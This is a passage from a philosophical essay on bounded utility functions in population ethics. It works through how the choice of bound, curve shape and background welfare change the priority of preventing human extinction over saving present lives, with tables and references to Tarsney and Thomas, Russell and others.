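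One response is to bound the difference that people make together. Rio and Renzo would then compare 2 trillion with 4 trillion and take the risk. Greaves and colleagues accept that this works within a group, but ask why that group should matter rather than the group of all agents. Humanity is a less arbitrary choice than Rio and Renzo, but bounding the difference humanity makes still violates stochastic dominance, because people can be uncertain about welfare elsewhere in the universe.

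Another response is to measure the difference after applying the curve, as U(B + x) − U(B). This avoids both problems, but U(B) is the same whichever option one chooses, so subtracting it gives the same ranking as the universe-wide bound.

A forum post, *Better difference-making views*, proposes sorting each option's outcomes from worst to best before comparing them. In the coin example, the sorted outcomes are 0 and 1 for doing nothing, 1 and 2 for the steady project, and 1 and 3 for the gamble. Compared with doing nothing, the steady project adds 1 and 1 and the gamble adds 1 and 2, so the gamble ranks higher. The post also suggests not treating inaction as a special baseline. On most of the resulting views, however, the comparison between two options can depend on whether a third is available. The post adds that these views may favour risky bets on the long-term future even more than risk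 neutrality does.

Russell describes a model between the two kinds of bound. It adds together separate bounded utilities for nearby and distant welfare. As with a difference-making bound, distant welfare doesn't affect the comparison when a choice changes only nearby welfare. Yet the model evaluates the whole universe and respects stochastic dominance by its own standard of goodness. To do this, it gives up the idea that only the total number of lives matters. If both parts follow the curve with K at 10^12, a trillion lives nearby and a trillion far away have a combined utility of 1, which is more than any finite number of lives could have in one place. In the coin example, if the welfare that exists anyway is far away, the steady project does give the better prospect. Someone who adopts this model has to explain why location matters so much and where "nearby" ends.

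### Consequences for the later steps

Anyone who chooses a universe-wide bound has to estimate B, or at least assign probabilities to its possible values, because the priority ratio in the running example rises from a million to a billion as B goes from zero to 10^18. They must also choose K with the welfare of the whole universe in mind, since a figure that seems large for human history may be tiny on that scale.

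A difference-making bound makes B unnecessary, but its defenders have to say whose difference they mean and which outcome has zero utility. If zero is the outcome where the agent does nothing, saving a million lives has a utility of about 10^-6 however large the future is. If the bound covers humanity's entire contribution, zero is a universe without people, and saving a million lives when a future of 10^15 lives is already secure adds only about 10^-12. The present benefit then counts for a million times less, which makes protecting the future look more urgent.

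Someone working with a single curve does not need to decide whether the bound applies to goodness or to utility. The choice matters if the reason for the bound is that new lives repeat old ones, since that is a claim about goodness. It also matters to someone who is unsure whether there is a bound and has to compare the stakes with and without it. On either reading, anyone who considers futures worse than extinction also has to decide whether to apply the curve to goods and bads together or separately.

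## Setting the bound and computing what extinction loses

The simplest calculation sets the background value B at zero, so that the only value is what humanity adds, and assumes that a surviving humanity has a good future. Other civilisations, bad futures and doubts about the bound change the figures, but this case isolates the bound's effect. Extinction leaves utility at zero, survival brings it to U(N), and the million lives saved in the near term are worth U(b).

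### The priority ratio

The priority ratio is U(N) divided by U(b). With the standard curve U(x) = x/(x+K), it is

U(N)/U(b) = (N/b) × (K + b)/(K + N).

The first factor, N/b, is the ratio on the linear view, which is 10^9 in the running example. The second factor is how much the bound reduces that ratio. If K is far larger than N, the second factor is close to 1 and the bound makes almost no difference. If N is far larger than K, and K is far larger than b, the second factor is close to K/N. N then cancels, and the whole ratio is about K/b. With K at 10^12, the second factor is about 1/1,001 and the whole ratio is about 999,000, or roughly a million.

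Because N is a thousand times K, the smallest cut in extinction probability that justifies giving up b rises from one in a billion (10^-9) under linear utility to one in a million (10^-6) under bounded utility. If there were 10^24 future lives, the linear threshold would drop to 10^-18, but the bounded one would stay at about 10^-6.

| K | Priority ratio | Cut in extinction probability worth as much as b |
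|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 2 | 1 in 2 |
| 10^8 | about 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 10^10 | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10^12 | 1 million | 1 in 1 million |
| 10^14 | 91 million | 1 in 91 million |
| 10^15 | 500 million | 1 in 500 million |
| 2.5 × 10^17 | 996 million | 1 in 996 million |
| No bound | 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion |

The bound replaces a multiplier the size of the future with one the size of K, which can still be very large. For the ratio to be near 1, K must be no larger than b. A K of 10^6 seems implausibly low, because it implies that saving a million people would bring the world halfway to the greatest possible value, and that losing the entire future would be only twice as bad as failing to save them.

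Average utilitarianism, which ranks worlds by average welfare, does bring the ratio down almost that far. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, give an example with a present generation of 10^10 people at welfare 1. One option raises their welfare to 1.5, and the other adds 10^17 future people at welfare 2. On total utilitarianism, adding the future people is worth 40 million times as much as the improvement. On average utilitarianism, if nobody else ever exists, adding them is worth only about twice as much, because it raises the average from 1 to about 2, while the improvement raises it to 1.5. The bounded curve with K at 10^12 gives a ratio of about 200 here. On the bounded view, adding people always helps, and they count almost in full until the total approaches K.

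Tarsney and Thomas measure both changes from a world without the future people, as the priority ratio does here. But they compare only the outcomes and leave risk aside, since they doubt that people who reject adding up welfare should simply maximise expected value. Leaving out risk matters a great deal for a bounded utility function, because the bound makes no difference when the outcomes are certain. They also measure the largest benefit to the present generation that is worth forgoing to avoid a catastrophe. If preventing extinction were certain to work, this would be 10^15 lives on both the linear and the bounded view. If the effort instead cut the probability of extinction by one percentage point, the linear view would allow sacrificing up to 10^13 lives with certainty, and the bounded view only about 10^10, which is still more people than are alive today.

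The exact curve matters little in this simple case. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) as an example of a bounded function. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, uses an S-shaped logistic curve with its midpoint at a world that contains nothing of value. For totals above zero, the two curves differ only in scale. If the tanh curve also reaches half its limit at K lives, the priority ratio in the running example is 1.8 million, compared with one million on the standard curve. The tanh curve is straighter at the start and then levels off faster, so each of the first million lives counts for less than on the standard curve.

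The choice of starting point can matter much more. If the bound covers humanity's entire contribution, the million lives add almost nothing once a future of 10^15 more is secure, and they matter mainly if extinction soon follows. With a 10% chance of extinction, their expected utility is about 10^-7, and cutting extinction risk by one in ten million is enough to justify giving them up. If the chance of extinction is below about 0.1%, the required cut is even smaller than on the linear view. The ratio K/b is therefore a cautious figure, which is right for people who bound only the difference each choice makes but too low for people who bound the value of human history as a whole.

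### Choosing K from a judgement about utopia

Nothing so far gives a reason to put K at 10^12. People have no direct intuitions about which number of lives would achieve half of all possible value, but they can say which gambles they would accept. Suppose someone thinks that a certain outcome with X lives is exactly as good as a gamble that gives the best attainable future with probability q and extinction otherwise. Extinction has a utility of 0, and the best attainable future has a utility close to 1 if it is much larger than K. So U(X) must equal q, which means

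X/(X + K) = q, and therefore K = X(1 − q)/q.

If the best attainable future has a finite size M that isn't much larger than K, the denominator becomes q − X/M. When q equals X/M, the denominator is zero and K is infinite. This is the linear view, on which a future a tenth the size of the best one is worth exactly as much as a one-in-ten chance of the best one.

The future that Moorhouse and MacAskill call common-sense utopia suits this test. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or beyond it if they choose, and all are wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and they can choose among many cultures and ways of life. Negotiation has replaced war, the natural environment has recovered, science continues to advance, and animals suffer very little. Moorhouse and MacAskill treat this civilisation as confined to the solar system. On the linear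 view, it would be worth almost nothing compared with the best attainable future, since humanity could in principle settle some 20 billion galaxies. Yet most people would probably say it achieves a large part of what anyone could hope for.

In an illustrative table, Moorhouse and MacAskill give common-sense utopia a value of 0.8 on bounded views, where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1. They don't specify how many lives it contains, but if it lasts for a billion years and each person lives for a century, the total is 10^18 lives. With X at 10^18 and q at 0.8, K is 2.5 × 10^17.

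This is 250,000 times the K of the running example, and it makes the bound almost irrelevant there. A future of 10^15 lives would have a utility of only 0.004, where the curve is nearly straight, and the priority ratio would be 996 million instead of a billion. If humanity's future were common-sense utopia, with 10^18 lives, extinction would lose 0.8 of all possible value, and the ratio would be 200 billion, compared with a trillion on the linear view.

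The reduction to a fifth follows from the judgement. If a future of X lives has a utility of q and K is much larger than b, the priority ratio for that future is (1 − q) × X/b. The bound therefore multiplies the linear ratio by 1 − q, which is the greatest risk of extinction anyone should accept for a chance of something better than the utopia.

| Chance of the best future judged as good as a sure utopia (q) | K | Priority ratio if the future is the utopia |
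|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10^21 | 1 trillion |
| 0.5 | 10^18 | 500 billion |
| 0.8 | 2.5 × 10^17 | 200 billion |
| 0.99 | 10^16 | 10 billion |
| 0.999999 | 10^12 | 1 million |

The first row comes from *Beyond Existential Risk*, which reports the common-sense intuition that no future is so good that we should give up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a 0.1% chance of that future and a 99.9% risk of extinction. Few people would disagree, but this judgement establishes only that q is greater than 0.001, and therefore that K is below about 10^21. It rules out the linear view but allows a bound so high that it reduces the priority ratio by only a thousandth.

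The last row is the bound in the running example. Someone who starts from a billion-year utopia would arrive at this bound only if they refused any extinction risk above one in a million, however large the improvement, even if it were a civilisation that filled every reachable galaxy with equally happy people. A person could hold that view, but it goes much further than the intuition that makes a bound attractive.

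Smaller gambles can also set a limit on K, without requiring anyone to imagine the best attainable future. Someone might refuse an even chance of a utopia ten times the size, with extinction otherwise. On the curve, this refusal is correct only if K is less than 1.25 times X, or 1.25 × 10^18 lives. On the linear view, they should accept, because the gamble offers five times as many lives in expectation.

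### How much the intuition can establish

These figures for K depend on X, which may not affect the intuition. The description of common-sense utopia says how many people are alive at any time but not how long their civilisation lasts. Many readers would presumably give the same answer whether they pictured thousands of years or a billion. If it lasts 4,000 years, it contains 4 × 10^12 lives, and with q still at 0.8, K is 10^12. The same judgement can therefore support the K of the running example or one 250,000 times as large.

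Someone can test whether they mean the higher figure by considering a shorter utopia. With K at 2.5 × 10^17, a utopia that lasts 10,000 years and then ends painlessly has a utility of 4 × 10^-5, because it contains only 10^13 lives. Anyone who accepts this K should give up that utopia for any chance above one in 20,000 of the billion-year version, with immediate extinction otherwise. On the linear view, any chance above one in 100,000 would be enough. People who bound value because they dislike gambles of this kind would surely reject both. But if they also say that the billion-year utopia is only four-fifths as good as the best future, no single K can represent their judgements. They need a curve that rises quickly over the first few thousand years and still has room to rise for much larger futures.

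There are reasons to distrust q as well. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that people who picture an ideal society may fail to account for scale. They also compare the intuition to the hedonic treadmill, in which people think life would be nearly perfect if some wish came true, then find new faults once it does. The inhabitants of a common-sense utopia might also notice that the world could still be much better. Their society might even have a moral flaw that they don't notice, for example in how they treat digital minds. These points suggest that q should be lower, which would make K higher. This moves the bounded view closer to the linear one and makes extinction a greater loss relative to present benefits.

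People's answers about utopia may be too unreliable to give an exact figure for K, but the conclusion needs much less precision. Even if X is only 10^12, which is ten centuries of common-sense utopia, and q is 0.8, K is 2.5 × 10^11 and the priority ratio is about 250,000 for any future much larger than that. To hold that extinction is comparable to the loss of b, someone would have to deny that the next thousand years of an excellent society add much value.

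### When the bound is too low

A very low bound causes a different problem, because many people have already lived. *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?*, by the population research organisation PRB, estimates that about 117 billion humans have ever been born, and that the 8 billion now alive are nearly 7% of them. Scientific American's article of the same title argues that this total is far too small. On PRB's figure, about 109 billion people (roughly 10^11) have already died.

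Suppose that K is 10^10 and that each of those past lives counts as one good life. The total is then ten times K, and utility is already 0.909. A further 10^15 lives would raise it to 0.99999, so extinction now would lose only about 9% of the maximum utility. Most of what could make human history worthwhile would already have happened.

*Beyond Existential Risk* argues that this limits how low a useful bound can be. To support the claim that all likely futures are either nearly worthless or nearly as good as possible, a bound has to be low enough for most surviving civilisations to come close to it. It also has to be high enough that humanity is not close to it already, because otherwise the size of the future no longer gives a strong reason to protect it.

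The table shows the range for the running example, which has 10^11 past lives and 10^15 future ones. It gives how much of the scale the past has already used and how much extinction would lose.

| K | Utility already reached | Utility lost through extinction | Priority ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^9 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 101,000 |
| 10^10 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 110,000 |
| 10^11 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 200,000 |
| 10^12 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 1.1 million |
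| 10^13 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 10 million |
| 10^14 | 0.001 | 0.91 | 91 million |
| 10^15 | 0.0001 | 0.50 | 500 million |
| 10^17 | 0.000001 | 0.01 | 990 million |

Extinction loses about half or more of all possible value when K lies between 10^11 and 10^15, roughly the numbers of past and future lives. The loss peaks at 98% when K is 10^13. If K is below this range, past lives already account for most of the possible value. If K is above it, humanity would achieve only a small part of the possible value even if it survived, and value rises almost in proportion to total welfare. Mogensen makes the same point about his logistic curve, which is nearly straight over the changes that ordinary decisions make. It may bend noticeably only over a change as large as human extinction, but if it rises slowly enough, it is nearly straight over that change too.

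The priority ratio falls as K falls, but it never drops below 100,000, even when extinction forfeits only a hundredth of possible value. This is because a bound low enough to make the future almost worthless also makes the present benefit almost worthless. With K at 10^10, saving a million people adds about 10^-4 to utility if nobody has lived before, but only about 8 × 10^-7 after 10^11 past lives. Counting past lives therefore divides the benefit by 121 and the loss from extinction by only 11, which raises the ratio from 10,000 to 110,000.

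Counting P past lives has the same effect on the ratio as raising K by P, so for a large future the ratio is about (P + K)/b. Tarsney and Thomas find a similar result for average utilitarianism. If an unaffected population is much larger than the present generation but much smaller than the future population, the importance of avoiding catastrophe grows with the size of the unaffected population and hardly depends on the size of the future population.

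But the minimum of 100,000 depends on the curve. The standard curve approaches its limit slowly, so it leaves a fair amount of value for later lives even after ten times K. The tanh curve levels off much faster. With K at 10^10 and the same past, it leaves only 0.003% of possible value for extinction to destroy, and the priority ratio is about 9,000. The choice of curve makes a twelvefold difference here, compared with less than twofold when nobody had lived before.

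The lower end of the range is also uncertain because not all of the 10^11 births so far led to good lives. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that since the agricultural revolution most people have lived in societies with some combination of slavery, the subjugation of women, cruel punishments and rigid hierarchies. If the whole human past were worth only 10^10 good lives, utility would now be 0.5 with K at 10^10, and half of all possible value would still be at stake. The upper end depends on N. If humanity could expect only another 10^11 lives, or ten centuries at the population assumed earlier, extinction would forfeit at most about 17% of all possible value, whatever the value of K.

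### The people alive now

Extinction would also kill everyone alive, and a bound on value hardly changes how much that matters. Mogensen separates these deaths from the loss of the future by observing that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too early, but in that case others will outlive them. Many people therefore think the deaths are only part of what makes extinction terrible, but they are a large part on any view that values the living.

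Eight billion lives are 8,000 times the present benefit b, which is a million lives saved for certain. If we give no weight to people born later, a cut of one in 8,000 in the probability of extinction is worth as much as b, because in expectation both save a million people now alive. If b consists of whole lives and people now alive have on average half their lives ahead of them, the cut has to be one in 4,000 to be worth as much.

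With K at 10^12, eight billion lives have a utility of 0.0079, and the ratio to b is about 7,900 instead of 8,000. With K at 10^10, the ratio is about 4,400 with no past lives and 7,500 with 10^11 past lives. The bound has so little effect because eight billion is either far below K or not much above the point where the curve begins to bend. But it greatly reduces the contribution of later generations. Without a bound, the loss of 10^15 lives is 125,000 times as bad as the deaths of the eight billion alone. It is about 126 times as bad with K at 10^12 and no past lives, and about 15 times as bad with K at 10^10 and 10^11 past lives.

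These figures apply to a catastrophe that leaves no survivors. Suppose instead that a disaster killed eight billion people but left the 10^15 later lives intact. If the curve covers the whole of human history, with K at 10^12, the loss would be about 8 × 10^-9, less than a hundredth of the value of saving a million people in a world with no future. This is a serious objection to applying a single curve to everyone's welfare, since the deaths are no less terrible for the people who die. To avoid this result, one can bound the difference made by each choice, though that has its own problems, or hold that duties to living people don't depend on the total.

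The present generation provides a useful lower limit for practical decisions. On Greaves and MacAskill's earlier figures, b costs about $4 billion, and spending the same amount on AI risk would, at a constant rate, reduce the probability of extinction by one in 25,000. That is less than a third of the reduction needed if only people now alive count. With no past or background, later generations make up the difference once K is above about 2.5 × 10^10 lives, roughly three times the number of people now alive.

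## Adding large amounts of value elsewhere in the universe

Someone who bounds the value of the whole universe has to count lives that humanity will never affect, because those lives determine where on the curve humanity's lives fall. In the running example, this background, B, is 10^18 lives, a million times K and a thousand times the future N. On the curve x/(x+K), including B raises the priority ratio from a million to about a billion, almost the same as on the linear view. If every bounded curve behaved this way, a large enough universe would restore the astronomical multiplier that the bound removed.

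### The claim that bounded curves become straight

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that humanity can change the total value of the universe only very slightly, because the observable universe is probably a tiny part of the whole, which very likely contains a vast number of other civilisations. Over a small enough change, a curve is almost a straight line, so they conclude that people who think the value of the universe is bounded should in practice act as if value were linear. *Beyond Existential Risk* repeats the argument and adds that such people would still care much more about losses than about gains.

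Any smooth curve does look straight over a short enough stretch, but what counts as short depends on how sharply it bends there. If U′ is the slope of the curve at B and U″ is the rate at which the slope changes, then

U(B + N) − U(B) ≈ N × U′ − ½ × N² × |U″|.

The first term is the linear approximation, and the second corrects for the curve's bend. The correction is negligible only if N is small compared with U′/|U″|, the inverse of what economists call absolute risk aversion. It is not enough for N to be small compared with B, because a contribution can be a thousandth of the total and still extend far beyond the range where the curve is nearly straight.

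On the curve x/(x+K), U′/|U″| is (B+K)/2, which is 5 × 10^17 lives in the running example. This is 500 times N, so the curve is nearly straight over N lives and the argument works. On the curve 1 − e^(−x/K), which also rises from 0 towards a limit of 1, U′/|U″| is K at every point. N is a thousand times K, so the curve is not close to straight over N lives, however much welfare there is elsewhere.

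### Three curves compared

The table gives the priority ratio for three bounded curves, each with K = 10^12. On the linear view, the ratio is a billion in every row.

| Background B | x/(x+K) | 1 − e^(−x/K) | tanh(x/K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| 10^12 | 2 million | 1 million | 570,000 |
| 10^15 | 500 million | 1 million | 500,000 |
| 10^18 | 999 million | 1 million | 500,000 |

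The three curves give the same answer when nothing else exists, and answers that differ by a factor of up to 2,000 when B is 10^18. Simple algebra shows why. On the standard curve,

U(B + x) − U(B) = K/(B+K) × x/(x + B + K).

The part of the curve beyond B is thus a smaller copy of the whole, with B + K in place of K. The reduction in size affects the future and the present benefit equally, so it drops out of the ratio, but the larger K remains. On the exponential curve,

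U(B + x) − U(B) = e^(−B/K) × (1 − e^(−x/K)).

This is also a smaller copy of the whole, but with the same K as before, so the ratio stays at a million. Far above K, the tanh curve is almost exactly 1 − 2e^(−2x/K), an exponential with K halved. The background therefore cuts the ratio in half. (At x = K, the exponential curve has reached 63% of its limit and the tanh curve 76%. If both are rescaled to reach half their limit at K, the bottom row becomes 1.4 million and 910,000.)

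The argument for near-linearity therefore fails for tanh, *Beyond Existential Risk*'s own example of a bounded function, unless K is much larger. It also fails for Mogensen's logistic curve, which has the same shape. The remark about losses and gains also fits these curves better than a straight line, on which equal losses and gains count equally.

The effect of a larger background B depends on how quickly the curve approaches its limit. If the gap to the limit shrinks as a power of x, such as 1/x or 1/x², the nearly straight stretch lengthens in proportion to B, and the curve becomes linear as B grows. If the gap shrinks exponentially, that stretch never lengthens. Some curves fall in between. For example, a curve whose gap is e^(−√(x/K)) has a priority ratio of 787 million at B = 10^18, which is most of the way to the linear figure.

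Fanaticism gradually returns as a curve becomes straighter. On the standard curve, a gamble whose chance of success is below a certain threshold can't be better than saving a million people for certain. That threshold is one in a million without a background, but falls to one in a trillion when B is 10^18. The exponential curve keeps the threshold at one in a million, but with the same background it makes everything humanity could ever do worth only about 10^−434,294 on a scale from 0 to 1. The values of the future and the present shrink by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. But keeping a promise, or anything else that someone gives weight to outside the curve, would outweigh the whole future. Such tiny values also make a great difference to someone who isn't sure what B is.

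On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, spending the cost of b on AI risk instead would cut the chance of extinction by one in 25,000, which is enough on all three curves. On the standard curve, the cut needed is one in a million without the background and one in a billion with it, so the background changes the verdict only if their estimate is too optimistic by a factor of about 40 to 40,000.

### A scale to match the universe

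A defender of near-linearity can reply that these comparisons use the wrong K. A K of 10^12 is large relative to human history so far, but a universe with 10^18 lives exceeds it by a factor of a million. On the standard curve, that universe has 0.999999 of the maximum value. If half of its welfare disappeared, utility would fall by only one millionth of the maximum, about the same loss as failing to save a million people in an otherwise empty universe. On the exponential curve, the loss would be smaller by more than 200,000 orders of magnitude. Few people who think about the value of the whole universe would accept these results. Those who reject them need a K roughly as large as B, or larger.

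With K at 10^18, all three curves are nearly straight over the range that humanity affects, and all three priority ratios are above 999 million. So there is a sound argument that a universe-wide bound acts like the linear view, but it depends on the size of K, since the ratios would be just as high with the same K if humanity were alone. Moorhouse and MacAskill similarly expect views that bound the difference humanity makes to be nearly linear in practice if the bound is extremely high.

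The reply creates a problem for anyone who adopted a bound because of intuitions about gambles. People who would refuse to risk a common-sense utopia for something better are usually thinking of human civilisation, and those judgements can support a K as low as 10^12. They cannot keep that K and also care about losing half the universe. If the only justification for K is that it should match B, the reply also makes K depend on astronomy. Someone who learned that the universe was a thousand times larger would have to raise K a thousandfold, although nothing about the value of a life had changed. Choosing K from judgements about whole universes is more consistent, but these are even harder to make than judgements about utopia.

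### Theorems about large backgrounds

Tarsney and Thomas prove results that seem to support near-linearity in general. They compare additive views, on which each life contributes value independently of who else exists, with non-additive views, on which a life's contribution depends on who else exists. They show that when the unaffected population is large enough, many non-additive views agree with some additive view about which outcome is better and about the relative sizes of the differences in value between outcomes.

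The case of average utilitarianism is easy to follow. Adding n people with average welfare w to Z people with average welfare c changes the overall average by

n × (w − c) / (n + Z).

If Z is far larger than n, the denominator is practically the same for every option, so the ranking depends on n × (w − c). Average utilitarians should then rank options by adding up how far each new life is above or below c, the background's average. This is critical-level utilitarianism with c as the critical level.

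Tarsney and Thomas illustrate the change with a choice between raising the welfare of 10^10 existing people from 1 to 2 and creating 10^32 people with welfare 1.5. If nobody else exists, average utilitarians should prefer to help the existing people, since the average would then be 2 instead of 1.5. But if there are also 10^13 unaffected individuals with an average welfare of zero, helping the existing people raises the average by only about 0.001, while creating the new people still brings it to about 1.5.

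The theorems cover several other families of views:

- Variable value views multiply average welfare by a function of population size that levels off. They also turn into critical-level utilitarianism.
- Views that subtract a penalty for inequality from total or average welfare become prioritarian if they meet some modest conditions. Prioritarianism is an additive view on which a benefit counts for more if the recipient is worse off.
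- Rank-discounted views give less weight to people the better off they are compared with others. If the weight never falls below some positive minimum, these views turn into total utilitarianism, provided nobody whom the choice affects is worse off than everyone in the background.

None of these views is a bounded function of total welfare. Variable value views come closest, but they become additive because of the averaging, regardless of how their function of population size levels off. A bounded function of total welfare involves no averaging, so it doesn't become additive for this reason.

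Still, one can apply Tarsney and Thomas's method of proof to the three curves. The method multiplies the difference that a group of people makes to the value of the world by a factor that depends only on the background, then lets the background grow. The view becomes additive if two groups together then count for as much as the sum of the two counted separately. On the standard curve, the right factor is (B+K)²/K, and the result is x, the group's total welfare. On the exponential curve, the factor is e^(B/K), and the result is 1 − e^(−x/K). Two groups of K lives then count for 0.63 each separately but only 0.86 together, so the view does not become additive however large the background is.

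Tarsney and Thomas find a similar exception, a rank-discounted view that does not converge to an additive view with any sensible weights. It multiplies the weight by a fixed fraction at each step up the ranking, so the weights shrink exponentially towards zero. With a large background, it implies that adding one excellent life can be so bad that no number of even better lives would make up for it, which they call crazy.

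### How much welfare there is elsewhere

The theorems matter in practice only if the real background is large. Tarsney and Thomas first estimate the number of past animals, assuming that at least 10^11 wild mammals were alive at any time since the extinction of the dinosaurs 66 million years ago and that a tenth of them died each year. This gives 6.6 × 10^17 past mammals, and a similar calculation for all vertebrates over 500 million years gives 5 × 10^20. They consider these figures very conservative. If a mouse counts for a fiftieth of a person, the weighted total for past mammals is still about 10^16. Weighting by both lifespan and number of cortical neurons gives about 10^13.

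These figures are the best evidence of a large background population, but they are poor evidence of a large B. They count individuals, and a curve applied to total welfare needs an amount of welfare. Tarsney and Thomas think it plausible that the average wild animal has a welfare close to zero, and perhaps below it, because most live briefly and many die in infancy. This hardly matters for average utilitarians, since a large population at zero still holds the average down, but it matters a great deal for B. If each past mammal had a millionth of the welfare of a good human life, B would be 6.6 × 10^11, which is less than K. If their average welfare were negative, B would be negative too.

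B could probably reach 10^18 only if there are advanced civilisations elsewhere. Tarsney and Thomas call this hypothesis entirely speculative, but explain why its effects would be so large. The observable universe contains about 400 billion galaxies, 20 times as many as humanity could reach. The whole universe is at least 7.7 times as large as the observable part, and so at least 154 times as large as the part within reach. If life arises independently in many places, at least 99% of it should be beyond humanity's reach. If other civilisations also fill their surroundings with good lives as thoroughly as humanity could, B is at least about a hundred times N, however large N is. The standard curve then gives a priority ratio within about 1% of the linear one, but the exponential curve still gives K/b.

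### What follows for extinction

Tarsney and Thomas apply their results to choices under risk by assuming that average utilitarians maximise expected average welfare, which seems to them a natural default. They then ask how much welfare the present generation should give up for a small cut in the probability of a catastrophe. Their example has 10^10 people alive now with welfare 1, a possible future population of 10^17 with welfare 2, a background population with average welfare zero, and a 50% chance of catastrophe. The table converts their results into the sacrifice, measured in present lives, that would be worth making to cut that chance by one in a billion.

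| View | Background population | Worthwhile sacrifice |
|---|---|---|
| Average utilitarianism | 0 | 20 lives |
| Average utilitarianism | 10^13 | 40,000 lives |
| Average utilitarianism | 10^20 | 200 million lives |
| Critical-level utilitarianism | Any | 200 million lives |

Even the lowest estimate of the animal population makes extinction 2,000 times as important as it would be if nobody else had ever lived. On the highest estimate, average utilitarians should care about extinction as much as total utilitarians who count the same welfare.

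But the results depend on the background's average welfare, which nobody knows. If it were 1.9 instead of zero, the sacrifice in the last row would fall to 10 million lives, because each future life would count only for the 0.1 by which it exceeds the average. If it were above 2, humanity's survival would make the world worse, and the case for extinction would be just as astronomically large. Tarsney and Thomas say that if advanced aliens make up most of the background, its average welfare could be very high, very low or anything in between. A bound on total welfare doesn't have this problem, since every good life adds something whatever the average elsewhere.

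Average utilitarians also face a problem similar to the return of fanaticism on the standard curve. Many of them reject total utilitarianism because it ranks a huge population with lives barely worth living above a smaller one whose members are very happy. But if the background population is large enough and at zero welfare, average utilitarians should also choose to add the huge population.

### Ancient Egypt

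All these results depend on letting unaffected lives influence a choice, which many philosophers think is a mistake. Separability is the principle that people and places unaffected by a choice are irrelevant to which option is better. The best-known argument for it is the Egyptology objection, which Jefferson McMahan and Derek Parfit raised against average utilitarianism. According to Russell, it would be very strange if a choice between two policies depended on whether an extra million people had thrived in ancient Egypt. *Beyond Existential Risk* makes the same objection to bounded views, arguing that their dependence on unaffected lives is absurd.

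The objection is weaker against a bound on total welfare than against an average. On a bounded curve, when the outcomes are certain, the option that adds more welfare is better no matter what else exists, so the background matters only under risk. Suppose that one plan creates 10^12 good lives for certain and another has a 20% chance of creating 10^13. On the standard curve with K at 10^12, the certain plan is better if B is below 7 × 10^12, and the gamble is better if B is above it. Someone choosing between the plans would therefore need to know whether more than seven trillion good lives exist elsewhere. A million Egyptians would hardly ever change which plan is better, since they alter the priority ratio by about one part in a million, but alien civilisations easily could.

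It may even seem reasonable to let them. If humanity is alone, a failed gamble could leave a universe with nothing good in it, and people might want to take fewer chances than they would if life were flourishing elsewhere. But on the standard curve, discovering flourishing aliens would also make preventing extinction more important relative to saving a million people now. Most people would probably expect the opposite. The discovery makes extinction a smaller loss in absolute terms, but it reduces the value of saving the million lives by a larger proportion.

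Separability also provides a direct argument for fanaticism, which Russell takes from Beckstead and Thomas. Everyone agrees that a larger chance of creating many people is better than a smaller chance of creating few. Suppose a distant galaxy will contain the smaller number of people exactly when the first gamble succeeds. The first option then gives some chance of an enormous total population, and the second gives a slightly higher chance of a small one. By separability, the first option must still be better. Repeating this reasoning, as in the stepwise argument, leads to fanaticism.

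Russell replies that unrestricted separability cannot be true if only the number of happy lives matters. His proof compares the St Petersburg game, W, with two other games, X and Y, which have the same probabilities but prizes one life smaller. W is clearly better than either. An extra coin toss links the games. On heads, X creates one life and Y creates twice as many as W, minus one. On tails, X and Y swap roles. Together, X and Y therefore always create as many lives as two copies of W. But because W is better than each of them, separability implies that two copies of W are better than X and Y together, even though the number of lives is always the same.

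One can avoid the contradiction by applying separability only to prospects with finitely many outcomes. This restricted principle still supports fanaticism, but Russell sees no justification for it except the intuition behind the unrestricted principle. He concludes that we shouldn't trust our intuitions about separability, even though they are strong.

Wilkinson's Indology argument, which Russell discusses in detail, needs only the weaker principle that a known background is irrelevant. We know less about the ancient Indus Valley than about Egypt. If fanaticism is false, a risky option that isn't better than a safe one on its own can become better once we add suitable uncertainty about how many people flourished there. But if a known background is irrelevant, the risky option would not be better once archaeologists learned how many did, whatever the number. Wilkinson thinks it absurd to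 favour an option when we already know that any possible discovery would remove the reason for it.

People who use the standard curve can reject the argument's starting point, since on their view a known background does matter, but people who use the exponential curve can't. However, the argument requires some chance of extremely large amounts of negative welfare in the background. The exponential curve has no lower limit, so such a background gives every option an expected utility of minus infinity. Russell's own objection is that fanatics also break the rule about future discoveries.

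### Leaving out what nobody can affect

A simpler proposal applies the curve only to things that a choice could in principle affect, which excludes the past and the most distant galaxies. Tarsney and Thomas reply that this abandons the idea of making the world as a whole better, because an act could improve the part within reach while making the whole worse. They also point out that in practice people often can't affect most of the lives within reach. Spending $1 million on bednets, for example, hardly changes how many people and animals there will be at each level of welfare over the coming decades.

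Their other objection is that people with the same values and information can end up working against each other if they live at different times, because each leaves out a different past. Their example uses average utilitarianism, but a similar conflict arises on the standard curve when there is risk. Suppose 10^15 people will live over the coming ages, and their descendants will then choose between creating 10^12 lives for certain and taking an even chance of creating 10^13. The descendants will leave out the 10^15 lives, which will then be in the past. They will choose the certain option because it has a utility of 0.5 and the gamble only 0.45. People today include the 10^15 lives, and the curve is almost straight by that point, so for them the gamble adds nearly five times as much expected utility. They would have a reason to bind their descendants to the gamble, even though both groups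 have the same information and values.

### Curves that ignore the background

The exponential curve avoids this conflict because its ratios do not depend on what already exists. Among smooth curves, only exponential and linear ones have this property. If B never affects a choice between gambles, adding it can only stretch or shift the utility scale, so U(B + x) must equal a constant plus a positive multiple of U(x). The slope at B + x is then the slope at x times a factor that depends only on B. This can hold for every x and B only if the slope stays constant or changes exponentially. There are three possibilities:

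- The slope is constant, and U is linear.
- The slope falls exponentially, as on 1 − e^(−x/K). Utility has an upper limit, but negative totals can lower it without limit.
- The slope rises exponentially, as on e^(x/K). Utility has a lower limit but no upper limit, and each extra life adds more than the one before.

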